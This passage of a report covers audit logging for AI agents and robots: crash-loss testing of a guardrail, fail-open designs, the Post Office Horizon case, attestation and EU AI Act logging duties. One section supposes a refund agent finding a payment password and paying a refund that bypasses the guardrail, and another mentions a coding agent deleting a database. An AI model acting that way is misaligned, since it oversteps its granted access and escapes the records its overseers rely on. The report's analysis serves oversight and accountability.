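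For new entries, Farley recommends ML-DSA, a US post-quantum signature standard whose security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November, Anthropic separately published a quantum method that solves some lattice problems faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the method speeds up attacks only on far larger lattices than the standards use, and advises users to keep their current algorithms and keys. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers agrees that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards but expects someone to improve it. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident"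 in the underlying mathematics over the long run. The US standards agency NIST remains confident in its standards and plans to retire older algorithms faster, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026). Its October report had already deprecated elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A log could carry an ML-DSA signature and a second one based only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. Such signatures are large. An ML-DSA signature of the size Farley recommends takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. That is more than six times the size of an Agent Flight Recorder entry. Signing one Merkle root for every 100 entries reduces the signature data to about 33 bytes per entry. Google plans to bring post-quantum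 signatures to websites in a similar way, by grouping certificates in Merkle trees.

The shop should also put its public keys in the archive before getting the archive stamped. Farley's receipts refer to a key that the issuer typically publishes on its own website, and that website may be gone by 2031.

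## What an intact log does not prove

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead the people who rely on it. Decisions may be missing, entries may be false, or the log may come from a machine that isn't running the software the operator describes. Some of the remedies take far more resources than computing a hash.

### When a crash removes the latest entries

The online shop's refund log had four entries, and a toy hash function gave them the hashes 61, 98, 55 and 71. Suppose the shop's database crashes and loses the fourth entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain now gets 61, 98 and 55, which match the log, and nothing in those three entries shows that there was a fourth. An anchored hash would reveal the loss only if the shop had anchored the fourth entry before the crash, and a crash tends to destroy the last few moments of data.

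Databases can lose entries this way because many have a setting that confirms a write before the data reaches the disk. The setting saves time, but if the database crashes in the next fraction of a second, it loses data it has already reported as saved, and by then the agent may have paid the refund.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a stricter design in a product called Oathpost, a guardrail between AI agents and their tools. When an agent asks to do something, Oathpost makes its decision and adds it to a hash chain in a database. It answers the agent only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it cannot write the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision.

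Shaw defines a complete record by five properties.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If the agent's software received a decision, the chain has exactly one record of it, with the same outcome |
| Single record | No request has two decision records |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that someone really sent |
| Chain intact | The entries are numbered without gaps and every hash is correct |
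| Failure setting honoured | When no decision arrives, the agent's software either refuses the action or leaves a marker that the action ran without one |

To test these properties, Shaw sent Oathpost 30 requests a second in 70 runs of 75 seconds each, and caused a fault partway through all but five of them. The 13 kinds of fault included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network, filling the storage and killing Oathpost itself. A separate program kept its own list of the answers it received and compared it with the chain afterwards. Over all the runs, the program sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. Each of those decisions appeared in the chain exactly once, and every chain passed verification.

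Shaw then switched the database to the faster setting, which confirms writes early, and killed it in five more runs. Seven decisions that had already reached the client disappeared, at least one in every run, yet every chain still verified. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it shows that the checking program can find a loss that the hash chain cannot.

The absence of losses in the main test is weaker evidence than the number of requests suggests. Losses are likely only in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, so Shaw treats each fault as one trial, and most kinds of fault had only five trials. If a fault caused a loss 45% of the time, five trials would still show no losses about one time in twenty.

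Because of the faults, 287 decisions that Oathpost recorded also never reached the client, and another 4,548 arrived after the two-second limit, when an agent's software would have stopped waiting. An entry marked "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action took place. To find out whether the shop paid a refund, an investigator must also check the payment records.

### What it costs to record first

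The strict order limits speed, because each hash depends on the previous one and entries in a chain have to queue. Across five repetitions, one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) before the slowest 1% of answers took longer than half a second. Each entry occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. Messages between the programs and preparing the entry probably took up most of the rest, so a better implementation could be considerably faster. Distance lowers the rate further. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between Oathpost and its database, the rate fell to about one decision a second.

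The refund shop would never reach such a limit. A company with 100 agents that each act every two seconds would need 50 decisions a second, which is close to the limit. But customers have separate chains, and four chains together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

All the measurements come from one laptop that was also in ordinary use. Shaw built both the product and the program that checked it, and stopped the database software but never cut the power. Shaw also assumed that every action passes through Oathpost and that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them, and at times several hundred entries were not yet covered.

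### Refusing or carrying on

A fail-closed system does not act when it cannot write a record, while a fail-open system carries on. Shaw lists several fail-open designs. NovaFabric, which records what agents do for later audits, drops entries when its collector is unreachable, because its designers decided that recording must never hold up the agent. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking rules, keeps its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when space runs out. A gateway for language models also has fail-open logging by design, and its developers reported that their first version had silently lost data in live use.

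The main reason for these choices is availability. When Shaw filled the storage, Oathpost soon refused every request until there was space again. A company whose customer service depends on agents may reasonably worry that a full disk on a log server would stop that service for an afternoon. Speed is another reason. A prototype by Beshane that Shaw describes handled about 27,000 requests a second when it kept records briefly in memory, but about 242 when it waited for the disk every time.

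Whether a system should stop when it cannot write to its log depends on the action. Refunds and database deletions can wait ten minutes, so they should fail closed. A delivery robot whose log fills up halfway across a road cannot safely stop there. The UN rule for automated lane keeping sensibly requires a working recorder before the automation starts, when refusing to start is still harmless. Some agent systems also vary the rule by type of action. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft requires a record before high-risk actions. According to Shaw, its latest revision adds signed statements that the log is complete, though these would still come from whoever keeps the log.

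A system that fails open should at least leave evidence of the gap. Oathpost's software on the agent's side writes a marker to its own disk before it lets an unrecorded action run. Shaw tested this in 20 runs with 17,810 calls. Every action that ran without a decision left a marker, and no fail-closed action ran without a recorded permission. But the product fails open by default, even for agents whose rules are supposed to be enforced, so a buyer who keeps the default setting doesn't get the guarantee in the paper's title.

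### Actions that bypass the log

Suppose the shop's refund agent can also run commands, and it finds the password for the payment provider's website in a file. It could then issue a €480 refund directly. The refund would bypass the guardrail, so the log would still be complete, but the system would lack coverage.

One of the standards drafts Shaw reviews concedes that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. The operator has to arrange the system so that no action can bypass the guardrail. The shop could give the password only to the guardrail and block the agent's computer from contacting the payment provider. It could then test the arrangement. Shaw cites a tool for this called guardscope, which compares the actions a guardrail checked with the operating system's record of what programs did, and sorts the actions into checked, bypassed and prevented.

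Comparing the log with an outside source also helps. If the payment provider's monthly statement lists 1,004 refunds and the log has 1,000, four refunds either bypassed the guardrail or were lost from the log. Shaw's checking program found the seven lost decisions similarly, using a list kept outside the system. The comparison is harder for a robot, because its operator receives no independent record of its movements. An investigator could compare the log with readings from the wheels, provided that the steering software cannot alter those readings.

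Staff access is easy to overlook. Engineers usually need a way to repair a system when its normal controls fail, and they may do so by changing the database directly, where the logging software doesn't record what they do. A court in London examined this kind of access in the largest English dispute about computer records.

### The Post Office's computer evidence

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. It was not an autonomous system, because it did not choose and carry out actions by itself. The dispute over it is still relevant to robots and agents because prosecutors offered Horizon's records as proof of what people had done, and the defendants had almost no way to examine the system.

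From 1999, sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, entered their sales and payments into Horizon. If the cash in the branch fell short of Horizon's figure, they had to make up the difference. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and Parliament quashed most of those convictions with an Act in 2024.

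Horizon had an audit log that was careful by the standards of its time. Fujitsu copied the branches' transactions to a central archive, numbered them so that gaps would show, and sealed the files with checksums so that staff could detect later changes. When the Post Office asked for data for a prosecution, Fujitsu staff extracted the transactions and signed a witness statement that described these protections and said the computer had been working properly. In many cases the Post Office never asked for the data and relied instead on the shortfall and the accounts that the sub-postmaster had signed.

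The seals protected the data only after they reached the archive. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, registered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't close as it should have, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon registered the delivery four times. The branch's recorded cash was then £32,000, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same fault had occurred 112 times in five years. A modern hash chain would not have prevented the error, because it would have preserved all four entries as Horizon recorded them.

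Horizon could also mislead people about who had done something. In 2012 a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, lost its connection while a customer was paying a phone bill of £76.09, and the system automatically reversed the payment. In the data that the Post Office normally used, the sub-postmaster appeared to have reversed it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, investigated the case and warned colleagues in 2013 that people could misread the same kind of data in a prosecution.

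In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court on a civil claim by 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters. He found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that its 2010 replacement was better but still had a significant number of bugs. Both sides' experts had agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct bugs that caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge concluded there was a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls like those the Post Office blamed on its sub-postmasters.

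He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the original version, they could make an inserted transaction look as though it came from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. Fujitsu did keep a log of staff with special access, but until 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off, not what they did in between.

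Much of the evidence about bugs came from other records, chiefly Fujitsu's list of known errors and the notes its engineers made when branches reported problems. The Post Office had resisted handing over the list. Perhaps the most useful lesson for anyone investigating a robot or an AI agent is to ask the operator for its bug reports, record of remote access and history of software changes as well, because the log of the incident may look entirely normal.

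### The presumption that computers work

A defendant in England who says that a computer record is wrong starts at a disadvantage, because courts presume that the computer was working. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly and that there was no reason to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997.

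The presumption was hard to challenge because sub-postmasters first needed some evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, argued at her trial in October 2010 that Horizon could have caused a shortfall of more than £74,000. Post Office lawyers had received a report on a bug in the newer version of Horizon a few days before the trial but did not disclose it. The bug would not have explained her shortfall, because her branch had used the older version, but the report would have helped her question the prosecution's claims about Horizon's reliability. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

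Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission went wrong by reasoning from simple devices such as breath-testing machines. Testers can check such a machine against a sample of known strength. They could not have tested Horizon so simply, because it linked thousands of branches and some of its bugs appeared only when a screen froze or a connection dropped at the wrong moment. A neural network that classifies traffic lights is even less like a breath-testing machine.

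Lawyers disagree about how much harm the presumption did. DIGIT reported the government's view that deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence led to the convictions, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Computer Systems and the Law* reports the same division among lawyers and legislators, and sides with those who want the presumption replaced.

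Disclosure failed badly, as the government says, and the presumption made that failure easier, because a prosecutor who does not have to show that a system works has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't. A duty to disclose known faults and to let the defence's expert examine the system would do more than bringing back section 69. Restoring that section would not be enough, because Fujitsu's witnesses kept signing statements in its wording after Parliament repealed it, and the statements became a formality.

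Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice collected evidence until 15 April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment that would remove the presumption and require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the relevant hardware and software were reliable, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the next debate, on 10 March, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister would instead act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, he was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this approach left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence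 is held to be reliable".

The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026). The presumption appears not to have changed since then, and the Starmer government, which had asked for the evidence, is no longer in office.

Other countries require more. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. He added that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. These requirements are not equally useful. India's current certificate includes a hash of the electronic record, which helps to show that nobody changed the file after someone computed the hash. Horizon's sealed archive could probably have passed such a test for the three false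 deliveries in Dalmellington.

The Ministry of Justice wants any English reform to cover evidence that software generates, including by AI, but not what a device merely captures, such as photographs and video. This would exclude the Tallinn robot's camera images but cover its software's reading of the traffic light, which seems right. The distinction is less clear for a car's event data recorder, since even a speed reading is calculated. The ministry also proposes to exclude breathalyser readouts, although software generates those too. The reason is presumably partly practical, since courts hear so many drink-driving cases.

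Some records are needed long after anyone expected. Capture, a system that the Post Office used before Horizon, ran from floppy disks in separate branches. By March 2026, the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the sub-postmistress had died. Lord Beamish, a campaigner, told the Lords that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had said it had no information about the system. Campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked from what individuals had kept.

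### Attesting which software ran

Fujitsu's customers at least knew they were dealing with Horizon. Someone who uses an AI agent through a website cannot easily tell which model is answering, or whether the operator has switched off a guardrail to save money. The agent's log might name the approved model, but the operator controls the log as well as the agent.

Attestation uses a security chip to provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's software alone. Before the machine starts a piece of software, it computes the software's hash, called a measurement. The chip combines this with the value already in one of its registers:

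r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

Here m is the measurement, and the other symbols mean the same as in a hash chain. Software can add a measurement but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything the machine loaded and the order in which it was loaded. On request, the chip signs the register values with a key that never leaves the chip, and the signed values are called a quote. A verifier, who should be independent of the operator, checks the signature and compares the values with those expected for the approved software.

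Sokolov used this method to connect an agent's log entry to the machine that wrote it. In his experiment, the quote also covered a hash of the agent's recorded outcome together with a random number that the verifier had just chosen, which showed that the quote was new. He tested four cases.

| What Sokolov did | What the verifier concluded |
|---|---|
| Ran the expected software and used a new random number | Attested: the signature is valid and the registers match |
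| Changed the measurement that represents the AI model | Contested: the signature is valid but the registers differ |
| Presented an old quote in reply to a new random number | Expired: the quote is not fresh |
| Attached a forged outcome to a genuine quote | Rejected: the quote does not cover this outcome |

An investigator would most want to detect the contested case, in which the log could show a properly authorised decision by an approved model while the chip's registers showed that a different model was loaded.

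Sokolov ran all of this on one workstation, with a program that imitates a security chip and a short piece of data in place of a model. He says this demonstrates the protocol and gives no guarantee about hardware. The results are also what one would expect from the cryptography, and they leave harder problems open. Many systems measure only the software that starts the machine, not the model. The verifier needs a list of approved values, which must be updated whenever the developer releases a new version. A measurement taken when software starts is of little use against an attacker who takes control of it an hour later. Attackers with physical access to a machine have also defeated trusted hardware, which matters here because the operator usually has that access.

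Attestation does not show whether the approved software works well. If the Post Office had been able to attest its computers, a verifier would have confirmed that they were running genuine Horizon software, even though that software had bugs.

### Showing that a guardrail ran

A quote that lists a guardrail among the software on a machine does not show that the guardrail checked a particular refund. To show that, the shop could run the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other programs on the machine cannot normally read or change. The hardware would release a signing key only to code with the expected measurement. A signature made with that key would be evidence that this guardrail produced the verdict.

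If the payment provider refused refunds without such a signature, coverage would improve as well, since an agent that bypassed the guardrail would have no signature to present. If the signature covered only the word "allowed", an agent could get approval for €80 and pay out €480, so it has to cover the amount, the order number and something that prevents a second use. Even then, the guardrail can only check the information it receives. If the agent describes a refund for a customer who never bought anything, a correctly functioning guardrail may approve it.

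### Proving what a model computed

An operator can also prove that a model produced an output without requiring anyone to trust the machine it ran on. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, which is rather like a hash of all its learned values. After a run, it produces a proof that the committed model turns this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof, and if it is a zero-knowledge proof, they learn nothing about those values. An operator that had substituted a cheaper model could not produce a valid proof for the one it had committed to.

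The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs need. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, the learned values that determine its behaviour. Running the model normally takes a fraction of a second on similar hardware, so the proof took well over a thousand times as long. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. Later systems probably need less computing for a model of the same size, but today's leading models are also much larger. Such proofs could make sense for a few disputed decisions, but not for everything an agent does in a day.

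Attestation built into graphics processors slows computation far less than a mathematical proof does. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's widely used H100 slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Unlike a mathematical proof, however, it requires the user to trust Nvidia and hope that nobody has broken into the hardware.

A cheaper check is to run the model again on a sample of logged inputs and see whether the outputs match. This is difficult because most language models choose their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that an auditor would need the settings and the exact starting state of the random number generator, and would also have to keep the arithmetic the same, because processors that add numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. An operator could plan for this by logging those details and keeping the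 old version of the model. For a refund agent, rerunning a few dozen decisions a month in front of an outside auditor would make regular substitution risky, and the shop could save the expensive proofs for cases that reach court.

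## European Union rules on logging by AI systems and machines

Most companies that log the actions of their AI agents do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs, but not before December 2027. From January 2027, a separate law will require some robots to record safety-related decisions. Neither law requires the hash chains or signatures that make a log tamper-evident.

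### What a high-risk system must record

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The logging rule itself is short. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the full text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

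1. spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially since its assessment
2. the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
3. the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 lets the provider choose which events to log, except for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on a station camera against a watch list. These systems must at least record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who checked the result. If a camera compares 50,000 faces in a day and reports 12 matches, the log must contain those 12 images but can omit the other 49,988. Omitting them protects passers-by, but nobody can then use the log to check whether the system missed someone. The minimum requirements also leave out the software version and the strength of each match,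 which an investigator would want after a mistaken arrest.

Normally, at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift that requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### Retention, access and incident reports

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out this duty for deployers. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may control very little of the log and would need a contract that gives it a copy.

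Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a legal dispute. In France, a job applicant generally has five years after discovering discrimination to sue, so six months would hardly be a suitable retention period for an employer there. Keeping logs also requires organisation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies often have retention policies but cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

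Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that a national authority can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request and must then treat them as confidential. A rejected applicant has no right to the log itself, but Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data.

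Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident as soon as they find that their system probably caused it, and no later than the final deadlines.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
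|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after learning of it |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes of an incident. This resembles the duty to leave wreckage in place after an air accident, but here the company keeps the evidence.

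The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) directs incident reports about high-risk systems in this group to the AI Office. The office can order a company to retain data, and during an inspection it can copy and seal records. These powers are the Act's closest equivalent to an investigator taking custody of a flight recorder, although the office has to decide to step in.

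### A recruitment system

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, so a tool that only converts CVs into a common format might not count as high-risk, but a tool that ranks people would.

Suppose an employer starts using a newly released ranking system in early 2028 and receives 400 applications for one job. The system scores each application from 0 to 100 and forwards those that score at least 70 to a recruiter. On 3 March, applicant 217 scores 64 and gets a rejection.

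The table is one reasonable reading of what Article 12 would require here. It draws on the data the appliedAI Institute recommends logging, including inputs, outputs and users' changes, and on the error details in a draft international standard.

| Event | What the entry would contain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The system scores an application | Time, application number, software version, job criteria, score and threshold | Deployer's monitoring |
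| It cannot read a CV | Error code, any further attempts, and who received a warning | Spotting risks |
| A recruiter overrides a score | The score, the new decision and the recruiter | Monitoring by both companies |
| The employer changes the threshold or criteria | Old and new settings, and who changed them | Spotting risks |
| The provider installs a new model | Both versions and the date | Detecting a substantial change |
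| Pass rates for two groups drift apart | The rates, the period and the number of applicants | Spotting risks |

The last event is the hardest to log because it cannot be detected from a single decision. If 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women reach the threshold, their pass rates are 30% and 15%, but someone has to calculate those rates, and the system may not have data on the applicants' sex. Ethnic bias is even harder to log because data protection law gives data on ethnicity special protection. The amended Act allows companies to use such data to detect bias only where other data will not do, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The best evidence of the bias may therefore be gone if an applicant sues a year later.

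If the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, it is a serious incident. The employer must then immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. The log would help establish when the gap appeared and whether a new model or changed threshold caused it.

### Start dates and exclusions

The logging duty for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, was due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The regulation also postponed the duty for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

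The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that covers incident reporting. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 or later, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then.

Older systems get a further exemption. A provider that put a model of its system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that the exemption covers the whole type and model, not just units already sold. A provider that released a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2030 without an Article 12 log. Software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for that long, so the exemption should matter less each year, although companies and regulators will argue about which updates are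 significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

Article 12 doesn't cover many autonomous systems. An online shop's refund agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and neither is a general coding agent like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would still apply, at least in part, to a surveillance drone sold to both an army and a police force, because police work is a civilian use.

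The Act's logging rules also mostly don't apply to cars, aircraft, trains and ships, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes new rules under those laws. This duty is weaker than a duty to apply the requirements, and it doesn't cover the six-month retention rule, which is in a different part of the Act. For cars, the UN rules on crash recorders remain more important. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists medical devices, machinery and aviation equipment as examples of products covered from August 2028, but of these, only medical devices will come directly under Article 12.

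### Recording by robots and other machines

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers industrial robots and many mobile ones. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction listed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Its safety requirements include two kinds of record.

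| Record | Machines | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the control system, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Machinery in general | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | One year after collection |

A machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether or not they were authorised. This helps reveal tampering with the software but does not protect the decision record.

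A pavement robot like the one in the Tallinn collision probably counts as machinery, since it is not a motor vehicle that needs type approval. The Tallinn robot was on the street before the new rules start, so they did not apply to it. If a similar robot were sold in February 2027 and its safety software counted as self-evolving, the maker would have to enable a year's record of the decisions that software made at crossings. A maker could argue that a neural network doesn't evolve if its learned values stay fixed between updates, and the software that misreads a traffic light may well be such a network.

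Manufacturers keep the records exclusively to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. The rule gives an injured bus passenger no right to see them, and a manufacturer could cite the word "exclusively" to argue against handing them over in a lawsuit.

The 2026 changes should close the gap for neural networks that do not learn after sale. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Act's logging duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logging, retention and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that performs a safety function, whether or not it continues to learn after sale. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP,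 a French occupational-risk body, stresses that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

### Two standards in preparation

Article 12 is so general that providers will look to technical standards for the detail. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was out for a vote until 10 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). VDE, a German engineering association, summarises the draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). A system would log events during normal operation, when automated monitoring finds something and when a person intervenes. For an error, the log would record its severity, any further attempts, the fallback and the recovery. The draft sets no format but offers a sample data structure.

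The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and connects it to the Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts events by the purposes in Article 12 and requires providers to keep reassessing which ones to log. It has a separate part for remote biometric identification. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

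Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached public comment. An undated StandICT.eu entry also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The last vote on such a draft usually takes about two months, so publication could come at any time or may already have happened. prEN 18229-1 is further from publication, because the committee still has to deal with the comments and put a revised text to a vote. In late 2026, a provider can use both as guides, but neither yet gives it legal protection.

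### Does the Act require cryptographic signatures?

The EU AI Act doesn't require signed logs, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention signatures, hashes or tamper evidence. A buyer could easily think otherwise, because companies that sell signed logs often present them as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, presents hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as part of meeting the legal requirement. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a developer's post written before the postponement, correctly notes that the Act sets no technical standard for automatic recording and that the call for tamper-evident logs comes from guidance written by others.

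The closest provision to a ban on altering logs is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. This may oblige a provider to protect logs from hackers, but it does not stop an employer from editing a log on its own server, because the employer is neither an outsider nor unauthorised.

The draft European standard goes a little further, with a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The free sample includes only the clause's heading, so the public cannot compare its wording with the law's. The contents list shows that the clause shares a single page with the clause on storage and the start of the next chapter, while biometric identification gets about three pages. A clause that short could state a general duty to protect logs or refer to the international standard,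 but it is unlikely to set out a signature scheme. In VDE's summary of the international draft, protection consists of secure storage, backups and rules about who may read, write or delete entries. Under those rules, an employee with permission to delete entries could still remove evidence.

The Act relies on penalties instead. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The fine is a real deterrent if the authority can discover the falsehood, but without a signature or an anchor it often could not. Another EU law gives companies a reason to do more than the Act requires. Under that law, a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by a supervised provider, carries a legal presumption that its date is correct and the data are intact. An employer could have its log's hash stamped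 every day for very little money, and would then find the log much easier to defend in court.

### Logs and data protection

A log of decisions about job applicants is very likely personal data, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. People can also ask companies to erase their data. Investigators, however, would prefer a full log kept permanently.

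The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, but the GDPR lets an employer refuse to erase data that the Act obliges it to keep. If applicant 217 asks for erasure in May 2028, the employer can refuse on this ground until at least 3 September. After that, it needs another reason, such as defending itself against a likely lawsuit. An employer that keeps such a log today already needs another reason, because the Act's duty has not yet started.

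An employer can reduce the personal data in its log by replacing names with codes. It could also record only what Article 12 requires, but this is risky if the employer reads the article narrowly. For example, the CV of applicant 217 may look unnecessary for routine monitoring, but without it nobody can check whether the applicant's score of 64 was fair.

Erasing an entry from a chained log breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to store the hash apart from the content. The employer keeps the CV in an ordinary database and puts into the chain only a hash of the CV mixed with a long random number, as in Farley's commitment mode. To erase the CV, the employer deletes both the CV and the random number. The chain still verifies, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test whether a particular CV was there. The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended a similar method for blockchains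 in 2018.

The hash is still personal data for the employer after it is separated from the CV, because an employer that holds the CV and the random number can match the hash to the applicant. It may not be personal data for an outsider who holds only an anchored hash, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. The score, the time and the application number can also identify someone, even after the CV is gone.

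Deleting the content also destroys most of the log's value as evidence. The chain would still prove that the employer had recorded a decision about some application on 3 March, but it could not show whether the decision was justified. For recruitment, the better compromise is to move the CVs to an encrypted archive after a few months, where only a few people can open them for a legal claim, and to erase them when the time limit for claims has passed. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported in summer 2026 that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them.

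## How a safety case is built, and how the Nimrod aircraft's failed

A log has no entries until a system is running, so permission to start the system has to rest on a safety case. For decades, engineers have written safety cases for oil platforms, railways, nuclear sites and military aircraft, so there is plenty of experience of how they go wrong.

### Piper Alpha

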